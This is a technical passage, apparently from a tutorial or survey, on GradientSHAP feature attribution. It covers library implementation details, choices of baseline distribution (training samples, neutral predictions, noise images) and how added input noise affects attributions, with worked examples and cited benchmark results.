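Creating the GradientShap object with `multiply_by_inputs=False` skips multiplying by the difference from the baseline, so the result is the average gradient along the paths. These averages do not add up to a change in output, but they can be useful for pixels because a black pixel can get a nonzero score even against a black baseline.

Multiplying the result by the average difference does not generally recover the standard attribution, because each draw has its own baseline. In the two-feature example from the previous section, without noise, this multiplication turns $(3.75, 1.25)$ into $(5.625, -0.625)$, while the standard attribution is $(5, -1)$. It works with a single baseline and no noise, because the difference is then the same in every draw.

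FoXAI's function for creating an explainer accepts the same option, but the function that calculates attributions never passes it on, so the multiplier stays on. Interpreto has a similar switch, `input_x_gradient`, but according to its documentation, the multiplier is the input embeddings rather than their difference from the baseline.

### Layer and neuron versions

Captum has two variants of GradientShap. LayerGradientShap divides the model's output among the units of a hidden layer, and NeuronGradientShap divides the activation of one hidden unit among the input features. Both have the same defaults as GradientShap.

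Captum's layer version still draws the noise, baseline and path point in input space. It runs the resulting point through the network and takes the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. It then multiplies this gradient by the difference between the layer's activations for the noisy input and for the baseline.

This mixture can give the wrong total even with unlimited draws. Take a network with one input $x$, a hidden unit $h = x^2$ and an output $f = h^2$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and all of that rise passes through $h$. At path point $\alpha$ the hidden unit equals $\alpha^2$, so the gradient of the output with respect to it is $2\alpha^2$:

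$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The hidden unit gets an attribution of 2/3 instead of 1 because the calculation doesn't account for the unit's uneven rate of change. As the input moves along its line at a steady rate, the hidden unit changes slowly at first and faster later. Captum's documentation describes the total as "very close" to the change in output, but this is guaranteed only in special cases, such as when the activations change at a steady rate along the path or the output is linear in them.

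One way to avoid the problem is to treat everything above the layer as a separate model and run ordinary GradientShap on it, with the layer's activations as inputs and baselines. Completeness then holds in expectation if no noise is added. Another option is LayerConductance, which Captum describes as an extension of IG to hidden layers that keeps completeness.

SHAP can also explain a layer if the user passes the model and the layer as a pair. It returns values for the layer's input, whereas Captum returns values for the layer's output unless the user sets `attribute_to_layer_input=True`. FoXAI uses the last convolutional layer if the user doesn't specify one.

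Captum's neuron version runs the ordinary algorithm on the activation of a chosen unit instead of the model's output. The attributions therefore sum, on average, to the change in that activation, which avoids the layer version's problem with totals. A user can also select a range of units, in which case Captum explains their sum, or supply a function that combines units in some other way. Unlike the other two versions, this one has no option to return the error in the total, so users have to calculate it themselves. The code example in its documentation names the argument `neuron_ind`, but the correct name is `neuron_selector`.

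### Repeating a run

Calling `torch.manual_seed` before GradientShap does not make the result repeatable, because Captum draws the path points with NumPy, which has its own random number generator. PyTorch's generator supplies the Gaussian noise, which is zero by default.

The example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* seeds both the PyTorch and NumPy random generators, with `torch.manual_seed(123)` and `np.random.seed(123)`. To repeat a particular attribution, a user should set both seeds immediately before the call, because every call advances the generators. The batch should also stay the same, since Captum makes the draws for a whole batch together and an image's draws can change with the other images in the batch. Running the calculation twice is a useful check when noise is on, because PyTorch's normal draws look "very difficult to make" deterministic, according to a comment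 in Captum's noise code.

For PyTorch models, SHAP's `rseed` argument seeds only NumPy, but the smoothing noise comes from PyTorch, so runs with `local_smoothing` above zero also need a PyTorch seed to be reproducible. FoXAI needs both seeds, even without noise, if it has to generate its own baselines. InterpretDL's image version needs only a NumPy seed, but its text version also needs a PaddlePaddle seed because it draws its noise from PaddlePaddle's generator.

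## Choosing the baselines

The baseline distribution $D$ determines what a GradientSHAP attribution explains. Without noise, the attribution explains the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output over $D$.

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a default risk of 30 percent. The average risk is 20 percent for all applicants and 8 percent for accepted ones. With all applicants as $D$, the attributions divide up 10 percentage points, and with accepted applicants they divide up 22. An attribution's sign can also change. If the applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average accepted one, income will probably lower the risk in the first explanation and raise it in the second, though neither explanation is wrong.

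Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues that $D$ should be chosen to fit the question. Explaining why a bank rejected an application rather than accepting it calls for accepted applications as baselines, and explaining how a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from the norm for girls calls for only girls. Some fields have no obvious reference. For models of the weather and other changing physical systems, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists three reasonable choices, depending on the aim: an average that varies by day of the year, a reference forecast, or another member of the same forecast ensemble. In bank forecasting, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* suggests that a broad $D$ can represent several plausible earlier runs.

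### Features that match the baseline

A feature gets no credit when its value equals its baseline value, so black pixels get none against a black baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient whose level is 0, IG with an all-zeros baseline gives blood sugar no credit for the high predicted risk, even though such a level would be fatal. In images, switching to a white or green baseline means that white or green pixels get no credit instead. With a single image of random noise as the baseline, the same happens to any pixels that happen to match the noise.

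A feature gets zero credit from any baseline it matches. Averaging over baselines fixes this because a feature rarely matches all of them. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) use noise images as baselines. They draw each baseline pixel from a standard normal distribution and clip it to the range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), so about 16 percent of baseline pixels are exactly black. A black input pixel therefore gets zero credit from about one baseline in six, but the others can still give it credit.

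Running IG once from the average baseline does not have this effect. For the model $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, the baselines −1 and 1 each give an attribution of −1, so the average attribution is −1. The average baseline is 0, which equals the input, so it gives an attribution of 0.

A feature can still get zero attribution with many baselines. In a linear model, for example, this happens when the feature's value equals its average in $D$. The result is sensible, since an average value does not explain why an output is unusual, but a zero is not evidence that the model ignores the feature.

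### Opposite results can cancel

Replacing one baseline with a distribution $D$ still requires choosing $D$. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this has "simply postponed the problem". It largely has, because the attribution without noise is the average of the IG results for each baseline, weighted by how often that baseline occurs in $D$.

The sign of an attribution can depend on the composition of $D$. In the two-feature example from earlier, the second feature's attribution is 1 with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and −3 with the baseline $(1, 3)$. If $D$ contains both baselines equally often, the average is −1. If 75 percent of $D$ is the first baseline, the average is 0, although the feature's attribution is nonzero with either baseline. At 90 percent, the average is 0.6. The first feature's attribution is 5 in every case.

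For this reason, the spread across baselines is worth reporting along with the mean. With equal probabilities, the standard deviation is 0 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so only the first result holds whichever baseline one picks. Running IG separately from each baseline, or from a random subset if $D$ is large, gives this spread. Single GradientSHAP draws don't, because each draw also depends on its path point. Even with the baseline fixed at $(0, 0)$, single draws for the first feature range from 0 to 10.

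Cancellation also affects feature-importance charts, which often average absolute attributions over many inputs. Hentschel points out that taking the absolute value before or after averaging over baselines gives different results. For the second feature above, taking it before averaging gives 2, and taking it after gives 1.

In a student poster, *Integrated Gradients in Finance*, Chen and Chen trained two kinds of network to predict asset returns and found that using different baselines could change the signs or rankings of IG attributions. Averaging over several reasonable baselines made the results more stable. Some of that stability is expected from any average, and it does not show that the average has the right sign for a particular question.

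### Training samples, one class or near neighbours

Training samples are the usual choice for $D$. Every baseline is then a real input with a realistic combination of feature values, and the comparison is easy to state because it is with the average output for the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues add that using training samples, unlike using random noise, avoids treating neighbouring pixels as independent.

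Even realistic baselines do not make the whole path realistic. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which the model never saw in training. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) objects that in medical imaging, scans of other patients differ from the explained scan in anatomy as well as disease. Some baselines will also belong to the same class as the input. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, gives this as a reason against sampling from the whole dataset, because same-class baselines are worse at showing what distinguishes the classes.

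An alternative is to draw baselines from the opposite class. For a slide that contains a tumour, the baselines are patches from slides without one. In a similar approach in particle physics, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, sampled baselines from background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists search through for a signal. This gave consistently more reasonable attributions than a vector of zeros. Baselines from one class suit questions such as "why a tumour rather than healthy tissue?" In a model with 1,000 classes, though, the user has to decide which class to compare with, and each choice can give a different answer.

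Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of each patient's own recording and use it as the baseline. Their method is meant for diseases that show up as something missing. In manometry, for example, which records pressure in the oesophagus, a disease can appear as the absence of the normal pressure waves. An all-zeros baseline would match the input where the disease is, so the attribution there would be zero. On three medical datasets, the healthy baselines gave more faithful attributions than zeros, ones, blurring, uniform noise or EG with 50 random training samples.

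The zero-difference problem becomes an advantage when the baseline is a healthy copy, because everything that the generator leaves unchanged gets zero attribution. However, a diseased area also gets zero if the generator fails to change it. Geiger and colleagues prove that a baseline closer to a perfect healthy copy has a smaller upper bound on its attribution error. They define the error as the distance from the attribution that the perfect copy would give, so the proof does not show that a healthy copy is the right comparison. For GradientSHAP, a generator could supply several healthy copies of each recording, which would form a separate $D$ for each patient.

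Near neighbours are another way to fit $D$ to the input. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives a reference input $b$ more weight the closer it is to $x$. One version of the weight is

$$w(b) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - b\|^2}{h^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In one of their examples, a model predicts the number of bikes rented on a day that was hot for the dataset. Compared with all days, the temperature raised the prediction, but compared with similar days it lowered it. The data show the same change of direction. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of 0.47 over all days and −0.08 over days with nearly the same temperature as this one, although −0.08 is a very weak correlation.

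A smaller neighbourhood also changes the total, which is now the output minus the average output nearby. As $h$ shrinks towards zero, so do all the attributions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore rescale attributions before comparing bandwidths, for instance by dividing them by their standard deviation across features. They recommend plotting the results over a range of bandwidths. They also suggest choosing $h$ so that the closest 25 percent of the data gets no more than 75 percent of the weight. Where data are sparse, a small $h$ leaves only a few effective baselines and the results become more variable. Distance also becomes a poor guide to similarity when there are many features, which makes raw pixels a difficult case.

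They tested the idea with two other SHAP estimators, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. KernelSHAP evaluates the model with groups of features treated as absent, and their method measures distance only on the absent features. GradientSHAP has no such groups, so the simplest equivalent is to draw whole baselines with probabilities proportional to $w(b)$. This makes the same kind of local comparison but generally gives different attributions.

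### Constant, blurred and random inputs

A constant baseline, such as a black image, needs no data and adds no random variation. Apart from its blind spot, its main problem is that the constant can carry meaning for the model. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* warns that a zero vector may carry unintended meaning in an embedding space, where each position encodes learned features. The mean input is an alternative, but it may be unrealistic when there are many features. Sarpong and Commey describe it as on or near the region that the data occupy, whereas *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that the mean state of a high-dimensional system often never occurs. For example, averaging many handwritten digits produces a grey smudge that doesn't look like any digit.

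Blurring the input removes detail that people readily recognise as missing information, but pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they get little credit and edges get most of it. Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a maximum-distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the allowed value furthest from its current one. No pixel can match this baseline, but Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, criticises it for still showing the outlines of objects in the picture.

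Tan also distinguishes between inputs that are uninformative to people, to the dataset and to the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but it gives a model that sorts black images from white ones all the information it needs. Tan instead adjusts an input step by step to make the model's class probabilities as even as possible, and uses the result as the baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) builds on this by defining the reference as a set of predicted probabilities, instead of picking a reference input by rule of thumb.

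Random noise baselines cover the whole range of pixel values and need no data either. They are separate from the noise that GradientSHAP can add to the input being explained. The best recent evidence for them comes from Kavak and Wachinger, who tested methods that use image generators to produce both a baseline and a curved path to the input. On three image datasets and two classifier architectures, a straight line from one clipped Gaussian noise image did as well as the generator-based methods or better. Averaging over several noise images did better still, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

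Shuffling the noise baselines that the generators had produced for particular images among the images improved scores on one of the nine measures, deletion, in every setting. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks how quickly the class score falls. Fitting a noise baseline to the input therefore seems to bring no benefit. However, the results for noise may not carry over from ordinary image classification to medicine. In a manometry example from Geiger and colleagues, a noise baseline put attributions outside the diseased region.

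The noise should not be centred on the explained input, although Sturmfels and colleagues tried one baseline of this kind. If it is, the differences between input and baseline average to zero, so without clipping, a linear model would get an attribution of zero for every feature. For other models, the attributions reflect only how the function curves around the input. Kavak and Wachinger avoid this by drawing their noise independently of the input.

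### The experiments of 2020

Sturmfels and colleagues compared many of these options on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They explained 1,000 correctly classified images, with 500 samples for each method. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and measured how fast the score of the correct class fell. In the other, they found the centre of mass of each attribution map and replaced a box of pixels around it.

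Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines in the first test. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. In the second test, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

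A test that removes pixels has to replace them with something, and that replacement reflects an assumption about what a missing pixel looks like. The result for blurring suggests that the test may favour baselines based on the same assumption. Using a fixed number of samples also complicates the comparison, because constant baselines tend to need fewer samples to converge than random ones.

Judging the maps by eye is also unreliable. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label. A simple edge detector produced a neat outline of each digit, while EG with training images highlighted the corner. The outlines looked more like an explanation, but removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

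### Equal or unequal weights

GradientSHAP normally samples baselines uniformly from the supplied set. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines are more useful than others and should get more weight. Their method computes IG from each baseline and then masks pixels in order of attribution until the model's output falls to half. If this takes $m_k$ pixels for baseline $k$, that baseline's weight is proportional to $1/m_k$.

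They used six baselines: a black image, a white image, the median colour of the input, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. Averaged over seven networks, the new weights changed the scores as follows:

| | Equal weights | Weighted Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.0575 | 0.0428 |
| Overlap with the labelled object (higher is better) | 0.4071 | 0.4554 |
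| Time per image | 0.60 s | 3.45 s |

The deletion and overlap scores both improved on all seven networks. The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights favour baselines whose attributions do well at masking, which is much the same as what the deletion score measures. Overlap does not have this problem, but it measures whether the attribution covers the labelled object, and a network may be using the background. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that overlap does not directly measure what the model relies on.

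One argument for equal weights is that weighting the baselines amounts to choosing a different $D$, since a weighted average over one set of baselines is an ordinary average over another set in which some baselines appear more often. In Weighted Integrated Gradients, the weights also differ from input to input, so every explanation has its own reference. The attributions still add up, but to the model's output minus a weighted average of its outputs at the baselines, and that average changes with the input. If the bank used this method, it would compare each applicant with a different mixture of past applicants, and two applicants' attributions could differ for that reason alone.

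Equal weights are also right when $D$ is a random sample from a population of interest, because they make the sample average an unbiased estimate of the population average. Giving less weight to a past applicant because the resulting attribution needs more masking would distort the comparison. This argument is weak for the six images that Tran and colleagues used, because black, white and noisy images don't represent a population whose average prediction anyone needs for comparison.

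Repeating some rows in the background data gives the baselines fixed unequal weights. In GradientSHAP this takes no extra gradient evaluations, because the number of draws stays the same.

### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Another approach is to select baselines by the model's output. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for the baseline of a two-class classifier. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of one half, and within the region that the data occupy. It should also be the closest such point to the input, so that the path doesn't cross the boundary again and pick up gradients from another part of it.

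Morasso and colleagues' search algorithm starts from a data point and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the class that the model currently considers less likely. The steps get smaller as the model's predicted probability approaches one half. On artificial datasets with two features, three features and 5,290 pixels, the points it found agreed with the boundaries drawn by existing tools, except in one case where a tool failed. They tested the baselines only with IG and only on artificial data, and they name both as limitations.

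They count the closest boundary point's all-positive attributions as a success. Those signs follow from the geometry, at least in a linear model. For the score $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2$ with the boundary at 0, the closest boundary point to the input $(5, 0)$ is $(4, -2)$, and the attributions are 1 and 4. The second feature would get 80 percent of the total for any input, because the shortest route to the boundary always runs in the same direction. With baselines that average $(0, 0)$, the attributions would be 5 and 0. The closest boundary point shows the shortest way to change the decision, but it can reveal little about what is special about this input. The first two conditions are easier to recommend, and many different baselines can satisfy them.

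Hentschel keeps a distribution of baselines but restricts it to inputs with a neutral prediction. The neutral prediction is the average outcome for regression and the overall class frequencies for classification. Canonical Integrated Gradients gives each training input less weight the further its prediction is from the neutral one. It then adjusts the weights so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.

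Hentschel's artificial example shows how this differs from using all the data. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, both features have a standard normal distribution, and the average output is 2. For the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1, Hentschel's formulas give these attributions:

| Baselines | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input, (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
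| All inputs (EG) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral inputs | −1.56 | 0.56 | −1 |

The output is 1 below the average of 2, so the attributions should sum to −1. With the mean input as the baseline, they sum to 0 because its output is also 1. EG gives the correct sum, but some of its baselines have outputs far above or below the average. Inputs with an output near 2 have a higher second feature on average (0.44 instead of 0), so a value of 1 is less unusual among them.

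In tests on real data, the choice mattered little for overall rankings of features but much more for single predictions. Hentschel trained a network on small images of handwritten digits and compared EG with Canonical Integrated Gradients on 540 test images. The two methods gave almost the same average importance for each pixel (correlation 0.989), but they agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55 percent of the images. In a model of house prices, the correlation was 0.996, but the most important feature differed for roughly one house in six. GradientSHAP explains single predictions, so these disagreements matter more to its users than the high correlations do.

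Hentschel treats the neutral comparison as correct and measures the error of other methods against it, so the tests show how much the methods differ but cannot show that the neutral baselines are more accurate. The efficiency of the neutral baselines depends on the data. For the same precision, EG needs 3.83 times as many baselines in the artificial example, but typically only 1.08 times as many for the digits.

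There may also be few neutral inputs. A good classifier is confident about most of its training data, so hardly any examples have predictions close to the overall class frequencies. In that case, the method has to include less neutral inputs. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), a companion paper, recommends reporting the number of remaining baselines and their average prediction.

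The companion paper also describes a version with equal weights, which produces a set of rows that a user can pass to SHAP or Captum as background data. For a model with a single output, it starts with a fixed number of training inputs whose predictions are closest to neutral. It then shifts this window up or down the range of predictions until the average prediction in the window is as close to neutral as possible. The neutral value can be a decision threshold instead of the average outcome, so a bank could compare a rejected applicant with past applicants who were on the borderline.

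## Deciding whether and how much noise to add

Noise is optional in GradientSHAP. SHAP and Captum leave it out by default, and GradientSHAP already averages many gradients by using random baselines. Adding noise can make the attribution more stable when the input changes slightly, but the attribution then explains a slightly different model.

### The smoothed model

As the first section noted, SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of the smoothed model:

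$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + e)\big], \qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\nabla f(x + e)\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey's condition for the second equation is that the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet this condition because their gradients are bounded. The equation holds only for signed gradients. Some versions of SmoothGrad take absolute values before averaging, so their result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

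A single ReLU shows what smoothing does. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, give its average output when its input $u$ has Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u + \eta)\big] = u\,\Phi(u/s) + s\,\varphi(u/s)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is the probability that the variable falls below a given value. The slope of this average is $\Phi(u/s)$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of the ReLU jumps at $u = 0$. In the one-feature model from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$. With noise of 0.5, the smoothed gradient falls only from 0.508 at $x = 0.99$ to 0.492 at $x = 1.01$. However, the smoothed model outputs 0.80 at $x = 1$, while the real model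 outputs 1.

Essafouri and colleagues object that noise switches on hidden units that are off for the actual input, so gradients flow through what they call "spurious, structurally incorrect" paths. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain $f$ at exactly $x$, but an explanation of how the model behaves around $x$ should include these units because nearby inputs activate them. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes input noise, random changes to the model's parameters, and blurring as ways to explain a "smooth surrogate" for a model.

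More noise gives a stronger guarantee of stability. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, if the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gradient of the smoothed model changes by at most a constant times $L/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so doubling the noise halves the limit. The gradient of an unsmoothed ReLU network has no such limit because it jumps.

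### How the noise level selects what the gradient shows

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) compares SmoothGrad to a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the output goes up and down as a pixel's value changes. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations, and averaging over noise removes the most rapid ones, so the noise level determines which range remains.

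For example, take a model with a small, fast ripple:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.05 \sin\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.05, but it changes the gradient at $(1, 1)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(6, -5)$. SmoothGrad gives $(2.84, -1.84)$ with noise of 0.01 and almost exactly $(1, 0)$ with noise of 0.03. Someone who used only the lower noise level would conclude that the second feature matters a great deal.

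Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that maps of squared gradients can contradict each other at different noise levels, and they show how much such maps vary for an image classifier. The proof does not cover GradientSHAP, which does not square its gradients, but the ripple shows that signed averages also depend heavily on the noise level.

Integrated Gradients (IG) doesn't necessarily remove the ripple either. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the two features are always equal, so the path never crosses the ripple and IG also gives $(6, -5)$. From the baseline $(0, 0.3)$, the path crosses several waves whose slopes nearly cancel, leaving $(0.84, 0.12)$. Random baselines can therefore partly replace added noise.

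### Noise in GradientSHAP fades towards the baseline

GradientSHAP scales the noise at a path point by $\alpha$, so it hardly smooths the gradients near the baseline. In the ripple model with a zero baseline and noise of 0.03, GradientSHAP gives $(2.48, -1.48)$, although the same noise was enough for SmoothGrad to remove the ripple. Most of the remaining ripple effect comes from the part of the path near the baseline. Doubling the noise to 0.06 only brings the result to $(1.74, -0.74)$.

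The shap-go package adds noise at full strength to every path point, and gets almost exactly $(1, 0)$ with noise of 0.03. This amounts to running Expected Gradients on the smoothed model, so the attributions sum to the smoothed model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines. When the baseline equals the input, every feature gets an attribution of zero.

Users of SHAP and Captum can get the same result by wrapping the model in a function that adds fresh noise to each input. They should leave the library's own noise setting at zero, or noise will be added twice.

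### What noise in the multiplier adds

The noise also enters the multiplier, $x_i + e_i - b_i$. Its mean is zero, but it doesn't average out because the same noise also moves the point where the gradient is taken, so the multiplier and the gradient are correlated.

Stein's lemma gives the size of this effect. For Gaussian noise $e$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a smooth function $h$,

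$$\mathbb{E}\big[e\,h(e)\big] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h'(e)\big]$$

Positive draws of $e$ give the value of $h$ a positive weight and negative draws give it a negative weight, so the average reflects how fast $h$ rises. The proof uses integration by parts.

To apply the lemma, write $p = b + \alpha(x + e - b)$ for the path point and split the multiplier into $(x_i - b_i)$ and $e_i$. The function $h$ is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ at $p$. A change in $e_i$ moves $p$ by $\alpha$ times as much, so the derivative of $h$ is $\alpha$ times the second derivative of $f$. The formula for GradientSHAP becomes

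$$\mathrm{GS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(p)}{\partial x_i}\right] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f(p)}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

The first term is ordinary attribution with smoothed gradients. The second measures curvature and is positive for a feature along which the model curves upward. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$, the second derivative is 2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and an average $\alpha$ of one half, the curvature term for the first feature is $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.25$. Noise therefore raised that feature's attribution from 5 to 5.25 and left the second feature's at −1.

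The curvature term does not depend on the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel can get a nonzero attribution even if that pixel is black in every baseline. For a quadratic model, the term grows with the square of the noise level, so doubling the noise would have added 1 to the first feature's attribution instead of 0.25.

InterpretDL's text version, which leaves the noise out of the multiplier, drops the curvature term.

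SmoothTaylor, an earlier attempt to connect IG and SmoothGrad, goes to the opposite extreme. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, wanted to do without a fixed baseline. They took noisy copies $z$ of the input and multiplied the gradient at each copy by $x - z$. The multiplier is then pure noise, and by Stein's lemma the average tends to

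$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Apart from the sign, this is the curvature term with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. In the limit, a linear model would get zero for every feature.

Goh and colleagues nevertheless report that SmoothTaylor beat IG on two image classifiers: its maps were less noisy and better at locating pixels that mattered to the prediction. This is possibly because they averaged only 100 to 200 draws. In a linear model, the error left in each feature's attribution after that many draws is typically proportional to the size of the feature's weight. The absolute values they plotted and scored could therefore reflect the size of the gradient as well as curvature.

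### Two nearly equal features

A model that returns the larger of two features, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, illustrates how noise and random baselines each affect input stability. At the input $(1.01, 1.00)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the first feature is larger along the whole path, so IG gives $(1.01, 0)$. At $(1.00, 1.01)$, IG gives $(0, 1.01)$, so changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit from one to the other.

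With noise of 0.1, the first feature is larger in about 53 percent of the noisy copies. In each copy, all the credit goes to the larger feature, so GradientSHAP averages two opposite attributions and gives about $(0.562, 0.500)$. After the swap, the two values are reversed.

Random baselines also work here, for example $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$ with equal probability and no noise. The first feature stays larger along the whole path from $(0.4, 0)$, which gives attributions of $(0.61, 0)$. On the path from $(0, 0.4)$, the second feature is larger until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.976, which gives $(0.025, 0.585)$. The average is $(0.317, 0.293)$, and swapping the input's two values again swaps the attributions. A small change in the input now only shifts the point where the larger feature changes.

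| Setting | Attribution at (1.01, 1.00) | Sum | Change after the swap, relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | 1.01 | 141% |
| Noise of 0.1, as in SHAP and Captum | (0.562, 0.500) | 1.062 | 12% |
| Noise scaled by $\alpha$, none in the multiplier | (0.533, 0.472) | 1.005 | 12% |
| Noise at full strength along the path, as in shap-go | (0.519, 0.486) | 1.005 | 7% |
| Baselines (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), no noise | (0.317, 0.293) | 0.61 | 8% |

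The main difference between the two remedies is that only noise changes the output being explained. Noise raises the sum of the attributions from 1.01 to 1.062 because the larger of two noisy numbers is on average larger than either number's mean. With random baselines, the sum is 0.61, which is the model's actual output of 1.01 minus the average baseline output of 0.4.

Random baselines do not always help. With the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, each of which has two equal features, the attribution is $(0.76, 0)$ and still flips when the input is swapped. Uniform grey baseline images could fail in the same way. Adding Gaussian noise to the input is more dependable, because averaging any reasonably bounded attribution over that noise makes it vary smoothly with the input.

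The average can also hide disagreement among the noisy copies, none of which gives anything close to $(0.562, 0.500)$. Essafouri and colleagues found a similar problem in a weather-forecasting network, where noise moved the highlighted areas to nearby places on the map, so averaging point by point blurred them. In one of their examples, the noise changed the forecast by only about 1 percent but visibly changed the attribution map. Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, computes a consensus shape from the maps. It first takes absolute values and rescales each map to sum to 1, so it loses the signs and totals that GradientSHAP provides.

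### IG and SmoothGrad on six image models

Whether adding noise helps depends heavily on the measure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* introduces ERIG and compares it with IG, SmoothGrad and other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. IG used a black baseline and 200 steps, and SmoothGrad used 50 samples with 10 percent noise. For each of 100 images, the stability test randomly changed the pixels 50 times, by at most 0.1 each time, and recorded the largest resulting change in the attribution.

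An appendix repeats the test with every method wrapped in SmoothGrad. The closest match to GradientSHAP is wrapped IG, which averaged 10 noisy copies with 20 steps each. It is the same as GradientSHAP with noise and a single fixed baseline, except that it uses regular steps along the path.

| Model | Maximum sensitivity: IG | SmoothGrad | IG with noise | Relative instability: IG | SmoothGrad | IG with noise |
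|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 30.3 | 102.3 | 141.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.046 | 0.218 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 25.6 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.045 | 0.266 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.044 | 0.218 | 134.2 | 16.8 | 21.3 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.038 | 0.181 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

Lower scores are better throughout. On maximum sensitivity, SmoothGrad beats IG on all six models, and adding noise to IG improves its score every time. Unlike the version defined in the first section, this measure does not divide by the size of the attribution, so dividing every number in a map by ten would make the map look ten times more stable without changing the picture. SmoothGrad also leaves out the multiplier, so its numbers are in different units from IG's.

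Relative instability corrects for this by dividing the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the input. By this measure, SmoothGrad does more than three times worse than IG on ResNet101. Comparing the two measures suggests that SmoothGrad's maps were very roughly one seventeenth the size of IG's, so a smaller change was still a larger share of the map. ERIG's results show the same effect. On ResNet101, ERIG is about 8,000 times more stable than IG by the first measure but 28 times more stable by the second.

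Adding noise to IG lowers relative instability on the three transformers (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3) and raises it on the other three models. The test used only ten noisy copies, and if it drew new noise for every altered image, some of the measured instability would be random variation between runs. These results do not support a general claim that noise makes IG more stable.

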